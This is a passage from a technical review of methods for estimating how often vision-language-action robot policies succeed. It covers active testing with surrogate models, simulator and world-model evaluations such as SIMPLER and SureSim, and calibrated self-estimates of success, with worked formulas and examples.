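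The evidence that the models have improved is stronger than the evidence for any particular success rate. Physical Intelligence ran π0.7 and its older models on the same tasks, and π0.7 was often far better at following unusual instructions and working on unfamiliar robots. Even if the company picked tasks that suited π0.7, that is unlikely to explain such a consistent difference. The 60% to 80% range is less certain because it depends directly on which tasks the company included.

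Current models can often handle new rooms, ordinary rewording of instructions, and short tasks that combine familiar movements. They can sometimes transfer a skill to a very different robot, especially with extra guidance such as generated images. They are much less reliable at long tasks described in a single sentence, precise insertion, and unfamiliar ways of handling cloth. A robot is therefore more likely to succeed at wiping an unfamiliar pair of headphones than at plugging in their charger, even if neither task was tested.

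## Estimating performance from a small number of robot trials

An owner or developer who doubts that published results apply to a new situation can run new trials. Each trial takes a minute or more and needs someone to reset the scene, so about 100 trials is realistic. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), which draws lessons from a robot-learning competition, calls evaluation perhaps the field's most important unresolved issue, because real trials are too costly and too few to guide all the decisions developers must make.

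A hundred trials in randomly chosen conditions are enough to estimate the average success rate over several thousand conditions to within about 10 percentage points. But an average of 70% could mean that the robot succeeds 70% of the time everywhere, or that it always succeeds on one side of the table and never on the other. Predicting whether the robot will succeed at a particular request requires the success rate for that specific condition. Most conditions will never be tested, so the developer has to infer their success rates from trials in similar conditions.

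### Active testing

Active testing makes these inferences with a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the robot's score in any condition and how uncertain that prediction is. The developer first chooses the factors that describe a condition, such as the position of the object and the height of the table. Each condition is then a list of values, $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, and the robot's score is an unknown function $f(\mathbf{x})$. As Liao and colleagues describe it, the procedure has four steps:

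1. Run trials in some randomly chosen conditions.
2. Fit the surrogate model to the scores.
3. Use a selection rule to find the untested condition where a trial would be most informative.
4. Run that trial, add the score to the data and refit the model. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the budget runs out.

This produces a predicted score for every condition. The developer should average these predictions to estimate overall performance. The plain average of the observed scores is no longer a fair estimate, because the selection rule may favour unusual conditions.

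### How a Gaussian process predicts a score

A common choice of surrogate model is the Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions tend to have similar scores. Suppose the developer has run $t$ trials, in conditions $\mathbf{x}_1, \dots, \mathbf{x}_t$, with scores $y_1, \dots, y_t$. For an untested condition $\mathbf{x}$, the predicted score and its variance are

$$\mu_t(\mathbf{x}) = m + \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j\,(y_j - m) \qquad \sigma_t^2(\mathbf{x}) = k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}) - \sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j\,k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}_j)$$

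Here $m$ is the score the developer would expect before any trials. The kernel $k$ is a function that takes two conditions and gives a larger number the more alike they are. The weights $w_1, \dots, w_t$ determine how much each trial counts towards the prediction. They are the solution of $t$ equations, one for each tested condition $\mathbf{x}_i$:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{t} w_j\,k(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{x}_j) + \sigma_n^2\,w_i = k(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{x})$$

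where $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance due to luck in a single trial.

The score formula starts from $m$ and adjusts it according to the scores in similar conditions. Solving for all the weights together keeps several nearly identical trials from counting as independent evidence. The variance formula starts from the uncertainty before any trials and subtracts the amount by which the trials reduce it. It contains no scores, so once the kernel is fixed, the uncertainty depends only on which conditions the developer tested.

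The kernel that Liao and colleagues use is

$$k(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{x}') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{(x_i-x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\right)$$

Each factor has its own length scale $\ell_i$, which is roughly how far the factor can change before a score at the old value stops helping to predict the score at the new one. If the length scale for table height is very long, height hardly affects the predicted score. Software chooses the length scales that make the observed scores most probable.

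This kernel assumes that scores change smoothly and that moving an object by 10 cm has a similar effect everywhere on the table. A real robot may succeed up to the edge of a region and fail just beyond it. The kernel also takes numerical inputs, so the developer has to decide how far apart two camera positions or two kinds of object are.

A small example shows how much depends on the length scale. A robot has picked up a mug from two positions 20 cm apart, with a progress score of 90 out of 100 each time, and nobody has tested the position halfway between them. Before the trials, the developer expected a score of 50, with a standard deviation of 30. Luck in a single trial has a standard deviation of 10. If $a = \exp(-(10/\ell)^2)$ is the assumed correlation between the halfway position and each tested one, the formulas reduce to

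$$\mu = 50 + \frac{2a}{1.11 + a^4}\times 40 \qquad \sigma = 30\sqrt{1-\frac{2a^2}{1.11+a^4}}$$

| Length scale | Correlation $a$ | Predicted score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.02 | 51 | 30 |
| 10 cm | 0.37 | 76 | 26 |
| 15 cm | 0.64 | 90 | 18 |
| 40 cm | 0.94 | 90 | 8 |

The two successes barely affect the estimate at the halfway position when the length scale is 5 cm, but nearly determine it when the length scale is 40 cm.

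Now suppose that the robot scored 90 on the left and 10 on the right. The two trials have equal weight, so the prediction is 50 whatever the length scale, and the standard deviations are the same as before. With a length scale of 40 cm, the model would predict 50 with a standard deviation of only 8, although the robot might well score 90 or 10 at the untested position. With more data, the software would probably choose a shorter length scale, because such different scores so close together are improbable under a long one. Two trials are too few to choose the length scale reliably, which is one reason to begin with a larger random batch.

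### Choosing the next trial

The simplest selection rule is to test wherever the standard deviation is largest. This tends to send the robot to the corners of the table, where a trial gives information about few other positions. Another rule is to choose the trial that would leave the lowest average variance over all the conditions.

A third rule, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), separates a lack of data from the randomness of the robot. If a robot drops a cup half the time in a certain position, its next score there will always be hard to predict, and after a few trials, more of them add little. BALD gives each condition the value

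$$\alpha(\mathbf{x}) = H[y \mid \mathbf{x}, \mathcal{D}] - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H[y \mid \mathbf{x}, \omega]\big]$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, $\mathcal{D}$ is the data so far, and $\omega$ stands for one version of the surrogate model that fits the data. The value is high where each version makes a fairly definite prediction but the versions disagree. A related rule, expected predictive information gain, favours trials that would be most informative about the scores in other conditions.

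### An experiment with 2,331 real trials

Liao and colleagues at the University of Minnesota tested these methods on a real robot arm in July 2026. They fine-tuned π0 separately on three tasks, with 120 to 160 demonstrations each. The tasks were to pick up a blue block, to set a cup upright, and to take the lid off a pot and put a green block inside.

They varied three factors: the position of the object on an 11 × 11 grid, the height of the table (three levels, an inch apart) and the position of the main camera (three options). This gives 1,089 combinations per task. After they removed those that the arm could not reach or where objects would overlap, 804 remained for each of the first two tasks and 723 for the third. They ran each of these once, at about a minute per trial, or roughly 39 hours in total. They gave partial credit, so a robot that only lifted the lid off the pot got 2 points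 out of 6.

With the full results in hand, they could simulate a developer with a budget of 100 trials. A program chose conditions one at a time and looked up the recorded scores. The first 30 choices were random. They compared several combinations of selection rules and surrogate models, including two based on neural networks:

- A mixture density network predicts a blend of bell curves, so it can represent a robot that will probably either fail completely or succeed.
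- A deep ensemble is a group of networks, four in this case, that start from different random settings and train on the same data. The model is uncertain where their predictions differ.

Active testing typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100 to match the best accuracy that random testing reached, measured by the root mean squared error of the predicted scores over all the conditions. On a measure that also accounts for how realistic the uncertainty is, it needed 50 to 65 fewer. Its results also varied less from one run to the next, which helps a developer who can run the evaluation only once. The best combination overall was a deep ensemble with BALD.

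At a minute per trial, the main saving is 20 to 40 minutes, though it would be much larger for a task that takes half an hour to reset. Liao and colleagues call random testing a strong baseline, and not every active method beat it. Their random baseline also used a Gaussian process to turn its scores into predictions, so a developer may get much of the benefit just by fitting a surrogate model to randomly chosen trials. The deep ensemble's advantage over this baseline is harder to interpret because the two differ in both the surrogate model and the way of choosing trials.

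The predictions were accurate enough to show which factors mattered. π0's score depended most on the object's position, somewhat less on the camera and least on the table's height. This ranking depends on the sizes of the changes, since an inch of table height is a small change, while the new camera position was about 2.5 feet from the familiar ones. When two factors changed together, the loss was roughly the sum of the separate losses, which is more than multiplying the effects would predict. This is consistent with the LIBERO-Plus results.

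### Where active testing fell short

The surrogate model predicted scores well even for camera positions, table heights and object positions that were missing from π0's training data. But the surrogate's own trials could include those conditions, so the result does not show that it can predict scores beyond the range of those trials.

The replay also left out some difficulties of real testing. The program could switch freely between camera positions and table heights, while a person would have to move the camera and table. Liao and colleagues assumed that a repeated trial would give the same score, because π0 behaved consistently when they repeated conditions. And they could measure the error only because they had already run all 2,331 trials. A developer who runs 100 would need to keep some randomly chosen trials out of the fit and check the predictions against those.

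The surrogate model was also less useful than expected for improving the robot. The researchers compared collecting new demonstrations where the surrogate confidently predicted failure with collecting them where they had seen the robot fail. Using observed failures worked better on both tasks. On the cup task, it raised the average score by 0.61 points out of 3, compared with 0.45 for using the surrogate's predictions. After the extra training, the score fell in a few conditions, so a developer cannot assume that a map of a robot's performance is still accurate after an update.

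Two kitchens differ in many more than three factors. *ROBOGATE* (2026) concentrates simulated trials near the boundary between success and failure. It notes that using Gaussian processes to select trials requires approximations once there are eight or more factors. The boundaries it finds in simulation still need to be checked against real robots.

Some methods look for failures instead of predicting scores across all conditions. *FATE-VLA* (2026) combines varied tests with a model that predicts which ones will fail. On four VLAs, it increased the failure rate by up to 29.7% over random testing. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) similarly searches for environments where a particular VLA often fails, and uses the VLA's internal representations to keep the environments varied. These searches are good for finding weaknesses, but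 their failure rates don't estimate how often a robot would fail in ordinary use, because the methods pick tests to make it fail.

### Borrowing evidence from other tasks

Liao and colleagues fitted a separate surrogate model for each task and left transfer between tasks to future work. An owner who asks a robot to do a new task needs that transfer, because there may be no trials of it.

Even without a measure of similarity, results from other tasks can improve an estimate based on a few trials. Take the beta distribution for the 16 published success rates that Sheidlower and colleagues collected. After the correction for luck, its parameters are $\alpha \approx 5.9$ and $\beta \approx 3.1$. If the robot then succeeds $s$ times in $n$ trials of a new task, the updated estimate is

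$$\frac{\alpha + s}{\alpha + \beta + n}$$

The results from the other tasks count as much as nine trials of the new one. If the robot succeeds once in five trials, the estimate is 6.9/14, or about 49%, with a 95% range of roughly 25% to 75%. If it succeeds four times in 20 trials, the estimate drops to 34%, because the trials of the new task now have more weight. This method is better than using the raw success rate of 20%, provided that the new task is like a random draw from the pool. For an unusual task, the pool could pull the estimate in the wrong direction.

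A more selective method gives more weight to results from tasks that resemble the new one. In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a surrogate model that predicts the distribution of scores from a policy and a written description of a task. A trial of "put the mug on the shelf" can change the prediction for "put the vase on the shelf", for the same policy or another. They choose trials by weighing the information they expect to gain against the effort required, because switching tasks means rearranging the objects or even changing robots.

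They tested the method by replaying existing results, as Liao and colleagues did later. The results covered 81 tasks from a HAMSTER evaluation, 29 from an OpenVLA evaluation, and 50 from MetaWorld, a simulated suite. The method was better than random testing at estimating average scores but barely better at estimating the full distribution of scores. The abstract of the published version reports a 50% reduction "in estimates of the mean performance" at a fixed cost, presumably meaning a reduction in the error of those estimates.

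The surrogate model predicted scores for tasks it had no trials of, which is close to what an owner needs. But those tasks always came from the same suite as the tested ones. Tasks in a suite often share a robot, a setting and a style of instruction, so the results do not show how well the method would work for a request in somebody's home. The written descriptions also leave out the layout of the scene.

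RoboArena's ranking model (Atreya et al.) also pools evidence across tasks. But it treats each trial's difficulty group as unobserved, so it cannot assign a new request to a group before the robot attempts it and can only average over the groups.

The best measure of similarity for such predictions may be the number of unfamiliar pairings of an object with a basic movement. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026) compares three measures on assembly tasks withheld from the main training, after the model had seen only a few examples of each. The number of new pairings had a rank correlation of −0.81 with success, compared with −0.52 for visual difference from the training tasks. One version of OpenVLA succeeded in 86% of attempts at a task with one new pairing, but in 42% at tasks with three. This breakdown covers only six tasks, and those with more new pairings, such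 as fitting a gear shaft, may also have needed more precision.

### Predicting failures without running the robot

A developer can also try to predict how a change will affect a policy without running any trials in the new conditions. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this for two policies trained to grasp objects on more than 3,000 demonstrations. Both succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials. One policy's success rate fell to about 10% when the researchers changed the table's height by a few centimetres, but hardly changed when a person stood near the table. Few people would have guessed this, because the demonstrations included objects in many positions.

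Their system, RoboART, makes its predictions in three steps:

1. An image generator edits ordinary camera images to show the change, following an instruction such as "add a person close to the table". It makes four versions of each image, and a vision-language model picks the best one or rejects them all.
2. The policy processes each edited image, and the system extracts the policy's internal representation of it. It then measures how far this is, on average, from the representations of the most similar training images. The distance between two representations is 1 minus their cosine similarity, the measure that Sheidlower and colleagues tried on task descriptions.
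3. The system flags images whose distance is above a threshold, and predicts a success rate equal to the share of images that it did not flag.

The system sets the threshold using ordinary images that the policy did not train on. If the policy succeeds in 65% of ordinary trials, the threshold is set so that the system flags about 35% of those images. If the system then flags 90% of the images with a different table height, it predicts a success rate of 10%.

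Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions for 12 changes, including coloured lighting, new backgrounds and added objects, with at least 20 real trials of each policy under each change. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between predicted and actual success rates were 0.8 and 0.7. The researchers say that noise in 20 trials would produce errors of roughly this size. But with a true success rate of 50%, that noise produces an average error of only about 9 points, so it explains only part of the second policy's error.

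RoboART treats unfamiliar images as a sign of failure, but Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024) point out in *RoboMD* that a policy can succeed in unfamiliar conditions and fail in familiar ones. Their system learns from recorded successes and failures which changes are likely to make a policy fail. In simulation, it predicted the effects of 21 unseen changes with 61% to 80% accuracy, depending on the task. They also tested whether it could rank a condition in which the robot had succeeded above one in which it had failed. It did so 81% of the time on average, compared with 54% for GPT-4o, a general model from 2024 that was given five examples to learn from, and about 50% for random guessing.

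Both systems predict how a known task will go under changed conditions, and neither study tested predictions for a new task. All of RoboART's trials involved grasping, and Sagar and colleagues leave multi-task policies to future work. RoboART also can't detect changes that don't show up in an image, such as a heavier object, and it examines only the first moment of an attempt, so it may miss later problems.

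*RACE* (2026) describes a related method that helps developers choose between saved versions of a policy by ranking them, using recordings of ten successful attempts and no new trials. It works better than the usual check during training, which measures how closely a policy's outputs match recorded movements. When the recordings differed from the training data, that check could favour the worse versions. However, RACE doesn't estimate a success rate, so even the version it ranks first may be too unreliable for the owner's task.

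## Estimating performance with simulators and world models

A developer can also run the actual policy from start to finish in software that simulates the robot and its surroundings. The software can be a physics simulator, which calculates how objects move from their shapes, weights and friction, or a world model, which has learned from video the usual effects of a robot's movements. Either lets the developer run many attempts at a new task without resetting real objects between them, but the results may not match the policy's performance in the real world.

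### An estimate with a physics simulator

SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes from 2024, is the starting point for much of this work. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, did not try to copy real scenes exactly. They wanted scenes realistic enough that policies trained on real robots would do well or badly in them for the same reasons as in reality. An estimate made this way has five steps:

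1. The developer replays a real robot's recorded commands in the simulator, and adjusts the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm follows the path that the real arm took.
2. The developer collects 3D models of the objects from an online library, or makes them from scans or photographs. Typical densities and friction values for each material are good enough.
3. To match the appearance, the developer puts a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copies real colours and textures onto the objects and the arm.
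4. The simulator draws the camera image, the policy responds with commands, and the simulator calculates what they do to the scene. This repeats until the attempt ends.
5. A program checks the final positions of the objects and records success or failure.

On a consumer graphics card, this ran about seven times as fast as real trials.

The third step can determine whether a model succeeds at all. Octo-Base, an open model, never succeeded when the simulated arm had its default colours, but succeeded in 29.3% of trials with one of the corrected versions. Li and colleagues then tested whether Octo-Base was also sensitive to a real arm's appearance by wrapping the arm in gift paper. It was more sensitive than another model, RT-1-X, as in simulation.

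Building scenes used to be the slow part of testing in simulation, but *RoboLab* shortens it to minutes. A user can drag objects into place or have a language model propose a layout. The software then simulates gravity for 300 steps, and if an object slides or falls by more than about 2 cm, it returns an error message so that the language model can revise the layout. Reconstructing a particular real scene from video can take an hour. Simulating an owner's kitchen would still require that reconstruction, or at least a careful choice of similar objects.

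### An estimate with a world model

A world model needs no 3D models or friction values. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses a version of the company's Veo 2 video generator, fine-tuned on robot recordings. An estimate for a new object goes like this:

1. An image editor adds the object to a photograph from the robot's overhead camera. A second version of Veo works out what the other three cameras would show.
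2. The policy receives the four images and the instruction, and chooses its next movements.
3. The world model generates video of what those movements would cause, in all four views at once.
4. The policy receives the newest generated images and chooses again. The cycle continues for eight seconds.
5. A person watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

The Veo system can reveal problems that start later in an attempt, such as the robot reaching for the wrong object, while RoboART evaluates only the first moment.

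### What it means for a simulation to be accurate

Developers often say that a simulator predicts real performance. This can mean three things:

- The simulator puts policies in the right order, from best to worst.
- It gives the right success rate for a policy, averaged over a set of tasks.
- It gives the right success rate for one particular new task.

A simulator can do the first perfectly and fail at the second. Suppose four policies have these success rates:

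| Policy | Real robot | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 45% |
| B | 80% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 30% |
| D | 40% | 20% |

The simulated rates put the policies in the right order, and because each is exactly half the real rate, the Pearson correlation (a measure of how closely the points follow a straight line) is a perfect 1. But all four simulated rates are too low. A developer using them to choose a policy would correctly pick A, while an owner deciding whether to let A handle a vase would think it fails more often than it succeeds.

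A correct average can also hide errors on individual tasks. Suppose policy A succeeds in 100% of real trials with a mug and 80% with a vase, but the simulator predicts 80% for the mug and 100% for the vase. Both averages are 90%, but someone relying on the simulator would be too confident about the vase.

Li and colleagues proposed a measure of ranking mistakes called mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For $n$ policies with real success rates $R_i$ and simulated rates $S_i$, it is

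$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big]$$

The term in square brackets counts only pairs that the simulator puts in the wrong order. If the simulator above had swapped B and C, B and C would each have a violation of 0.20 and the others none, so the MMRV would be 0.10. Swapping two policies with nearly equal real rates would add almost nothing to the MMRV. Like a correlation, the MMRV does not measure whether the simulated rates are right.

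### How well simulations rank policies

SIMPLER ranked its first set of policies well. Li and colleagues compared six policies on Google's robot and found an average Pearson correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real performance, with an MMRV of 0.056. Comparing the policies' outputs with recorded movements, the usual check during training, gave a correlation of only 0.31. But one of the six policies came from the very beginning of its training and another from 15% of the way through, so they were easier to rank than six fully trained policies would be.

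*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) ran a harder test of five newer policies, including π0.5, on nine tasks in the real world and in up to three simulators. The tests changed the scene's appearance, its layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects. The average rank correlation between simulated and real results was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. The SIMPLER figure is not directly comparable with the 2024 result because the robot and tasks were different.

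These correlations are uncertain because they compare only five policies. A random ordering of five policies would give a rank correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders). The real-world rates also came from only five trials for each policy, task and type of change.

The researchers then fine-tuned the policies on a few simulated demonstrations so that unfamiliar graphics would not impair their performance. Ten demonstrations per task raised REALM's rank correlation to 0.875. With 20, the simulation became worse than before at showing which changes do the most harm, probably because the policies had started to memorise the simulated scenes. This training is meant to make the estimate more realistic, and some policies scored lower on some tasks afterwards.

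In another test, the researchers replaced a banana with a carrot, a cucumber and other objects. The success rates changed, but the ranking of the policies did not. This helps someone choose a policy, but it also means a correct ranking is little evidence of how often the robot will succeed with a particular object.

*RoboLab* compared its results with the real trials in RoboArena. Both ranked four policies in the same order, a rank correlation of 1.00, but the Pearson correlation was 0.68. Two random rankings of four policies would match one time in 24. RoboArena's scores are relative, so they cannot be used to check the accuracy of RoboLab's success rates, and *RoboLab* leaves agreement on individual tasks to future work. NVIDIA likewise limits its claim on the leaderboard to agreement "at a benchmark level".

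None of the four policies was a language-model agent like AMP1, which now leads that leaderboard, so the comparison gives little reason to think AMP1 would be equally far ahead on a real robot. For example, AMP1 uses depth images, which may be cleaner in simulation than from a real camera.

*MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares simulated and real results separately for each type of task. For picking up objects, its simulated results had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 RoboArena tasks. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive but less certain, because there were fewer real trials.

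World models can rank policies too. Google DeepMind compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and the Veo world model ranked them accurately. It also ranked five of the versions well when the background changed or a soft toy was added. All the versions did badly when they had to pick up unfamiliar objects, so there was less difference between them to detect.

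### How accurate the success rates are

The evidence on success rates is weaker. Li and colleagues say they aimed for relative performance rather than an exact copy of real behaviour. For three policies that opened and closed drawers, SIMPLER's success rates differed from the real ones by an average of 27 percentage points before the researchers matched the simulated scene's appearance to the real one, and by 14 points afterwards.

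The Veo system's predicted success rates were generally too low. For the best policy, it correctly predicted that the toys would lower the success rate least, a new background would lower it more, and a new object would lower it most. The correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.86, but over only a few conditions. Ranking the changes could be more useful to an owner than ranking policies, because it shows which changes most reduce their own robot's performance.

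X2Real, a simulated suite that X Square Robot released in September 2026, tests single tasks more directly. The company recreated eight real tasks in simulation and matched the simulated arms to the real ones to within millimetres (*X2Real Technical Report*, 2026). It then fine-tuned its Wall-OSS-0.5 model on real demonstrations only and compared the model's performance on each task in simulation and in the real world.

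The company's headline correlation of 0.84 is for progress scores. For success rates, the correlation is 0.74, and with eight tasks the 95% confidence interval is about 0.07 to 0.95. The three tasks that needed precision lowered the success-rate correlation, which was 0.96 on the five easier tasks, such as sorting blocks by colour.

Two of the tasks show what lies behind these numbers:

| Task | Real robot | Simulator |
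|---|---|---|
| Put a spoon in a bowl | 100% | 80% |
| Put glasses on a shelf | 70% | 0% |

The simulated success rate for the spoon task was roughly right, but the simulated robot behaved differently from the real one. The real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while in one typical simulated attempt it needed about ten. The simulated robot could not retry as often with the glasses, because their legs could fold when it misplaced them, and the policy had never learned to handle folded glasses. An owner who relied on the simulator would have rejected the glasses task, even though the real robot succeeds at it more often than not.

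### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

If a simulator is consistently too pessimistic, a few real trials can show by how much. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, turned this idea into a method called SureSim. The developer simulates a large number of situations, picks $n$ of them at random and also tests those on the real robot. Let $Y_i$ be the real score in situation $i$, $f_i$ the simulated score, and $N$ the number of situations with only a simulated score. The estimate of the average real score is

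$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

The first term is the simulated average, and the second corrects it by the average error in the situations that the developer tested both in simulation and on the real robot.

In one experiment, a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate attempted the same task with about 120 other objects. For 60 of these objects, its average progress was 24.6% in reality and 18.8% in simulation, so the simulator's average was 5.8 points too low. Average progress across all 760 simulated objects was 17.5%. Adding the 5.8 points gives an estimate of about 23.3% for real-world progress on those objects.

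SureSim also gives a confidence interval that is valid for any number of trials, however poor the simulator is. With 60 real trials alone, the 90% interval for this policy was 18.7 points wide on average. The extra simulations narrowed it to 16.0 points, which would otherwise have taken over 25% more effort on the real robot, by the researchers' reckoning. (Each "trial" here is the average of five attempts with one object.)

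The guarantee requires the real tests to be a random sample of the situations the developer wants to know about. Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet this condition because most of their simulated objects came from an online collection and had no real counterparts.

More simulation helps only up to a point. With a very large $N$, the uncertainty in the simulated average almost disappears, but the uncertainty in the correction remains. Its variance per trial is

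$$\sigma_{Y-f}^2 = \sigma_Y^2+\sigma_f^2-2\rho\,\sigma_Y\sigma_f$$

where $\sigma_Y$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of the real and simulated scores and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Simulation can help only if this is less than $\sigma_Y^2$, the variance without any simulation, which means that $\rho$ must be greater than $\sigma_f/(2\sigma_Y)$. If real and simulated scores vary equally, the correlation has to be above 0.5.

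The three experiments fit this rule:

| Policy | Real average | Simulated average | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 24.6% | 18.8% | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 |
| π0, four starting positions | 82.5% | 82.0% | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 |
| π0, three easy positions | 98.3% | 93.2% | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 |

Simulation saved over 20% of the real trials in the second experiment and none in the third. In the third, π0 succeeded with almost every object from the easy positions, and the simulator did not predict its few failures. Correcting the simulated scores doubled the variance, so the developer would have gotten a better estimate without the simulator.

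The simulated average in that third experiment was still only 5 points from the real one. A simulator can evidently be nearly right about the average yet give no information about which objects will be difficult for the robot. Developers can check for this by calculating the correlation from the first few dozen paired trials before running thousands of simulations.

SureSim estimates a robot's average performance across many situations, such as different objects in different places. An owner who wants to know the robot's success rate with one particular vase would need real trials with that vase, or with objects that are difficult in the same ways.

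### Contact, cloth, liquids and imagined success

Physics simulators are least reliable when small forces determine the outcome. A slight error in friction can greatly affect whether a ring slides down a rod, though it may not matter when a robot lifts a block. Li and colleagues chose mostly rigid objects for SIMPLER because simulators can approximate their motion. *RoboLab* also concentrates on rigid objects, so its agreement with RoboArena is not evidence that it can predict how well a robot folds a shirt.

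Google DeepMind's researchers think video models could avoid this problem, since a model trained on enough video might predict how a towel folds or how water pours without anyone programming the physics. But they tested their system only on pick-and-place tasks, and they report that contact with small objects is still difficult to simulate. The system's eight-second predictions are also too short for many household jobs.

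A world model can also generate physically impossible events. In one Veo video, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Such an error can make a failure look like a success, for example if the video shows a cup in the gripper after a grasp that would have missed. The risk is probably greater when most of the training videos show robots succeeding.

The Veo system's low predicted success rates do not rule out false successes in its videos. Suppose a robot would really succeed in 60 of 100 attempts, and the world model shows 25 of those successes as failures and 5 of the failures as successes. It then predicts a success rate of 40%, which is too low, yet 5 of those 40 predicted successes would really be failures. Repeating some of the attempts on a real robot can correct the average, but it does not show which of the other videos are wrong.

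World models can still help find dangers that people would not want to test on a real robot. Google DeepMind's researchers generated hazardous scenes and observed how the best policy behaved in them. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when asked to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors inside when asked to shut it. The researchers then staged both scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes. They do not report how many predicted accidents failed to happen in reality, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

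## Asking the robot for its chance of success before it starts

An owner who wants a vase put on a shelf this afternoon probably won't prepare new trials or simulations. It would be easier if the robot system estimated its own probability of success as soon as it received the request. This self-estimate would be based only on the instruction, the first camera images and the robot's joint positions.

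People can ask a chatbot how sure it is, but VLAs mostly output movements. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) points out that current VLAs lack the language skills to answer questions about their own confidence. Researchers therefore calculate a VLA's confidence from numbers inside the model.

### How to score a self-estimate

A self-estimate is calibrated if the robot succeeds in 80% of the attempts for which the estimate is 80%, in 30% of those for which it is 30%, and so on. In symbols,

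$$P(Y=1 \mid C=c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

where $C$ is the stated probability and $Y$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Researchers commonly use three measures to score self-estimates:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated and observed success. The researcher sorts the attempts into groups with similar estimates and compares each group's average estimate with its success rate.
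- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome. Lower is better.
- Failure AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure had a lower estimate than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the estimates cannot tell failures from successes, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

For $N$ attempts with estimates $c_i$ and outcomes $y_i$, sorted into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$, the formulas for ECE and the Brier score are

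$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{success rate}(B_m) - \text{average estimate}(B_m)\big| \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

Suppose a robot makes ten attempts and succeeds in eight. Two programs, A and B, gave these estimates beforehand:

| Attempts | Outcome | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Success | 80% | 90% |
| 1 | Success | 80% | 40% |
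| 2 | Failure | 80% | 40% |

Program A has an ECE of 0, because it always predicted an 80% chance of success and the robot succeeded 80% of the time. Program B predicted 90% for the first seven attempts, which was too low because all seven succeeded. It predicted 40% for the other three, which was too high because only one (33%) succeeded. Its ECE is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.067 = 0.09.

Program B is still far more useful. An owner who supervised only the three attempts with low estimates would have been there for both failures, while program A's estimates don't help the owner choose which attempts to watch. The other measures show this difference. The Brier score is 0.16 for program A and 0.075 for program B, and the failure AUROC is 0.5 for A and 0.94 for B.

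The 0.16 is an example of a general rule. If a robot has a success rate of $p$ and a program always states $p$, its Brier score is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

A self-estimate should beat this number. Otherwise the owner might as well use the average success rate.

The same thing happens with real models. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a self-estimate of the same name and tested it with π0.5 on three groups of LIBERO tasks, comparing it with a program that gave every attempt the average success rate from earlier trials. That program had the lowest calibration error of all the methods compared, 0.017 against 0.062 for VLAConf. But its failure AUROC was 0.5, which is no better than chance, while VLAConf's was 0.876. VLAConf also had the better Brier score, 0.068 against 0.094. The estimates were made halfway through each attempt, when a robot may already have dropped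 something, so these results do not show how well VLAConf works before the robot moves.

### Probabilities of the next movement

Some VLAs choose a movement in much the same way as a language model chooses a word. OpenVLA divides each movement into seven parts: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. For each part, it calculates a probability for every possible value and picks the most probable one. Zollo and Zemel's basic self-estimate is the average of these top probabilities,

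$$c = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7}\max_k\, p_k^{(d)}$$

where $p_k^{(d)}$ is the probability of value $k$ for part $d$. If the top probability is 0.9 for six of the parts and 0.3 for the other, the self-estimate is 81%.

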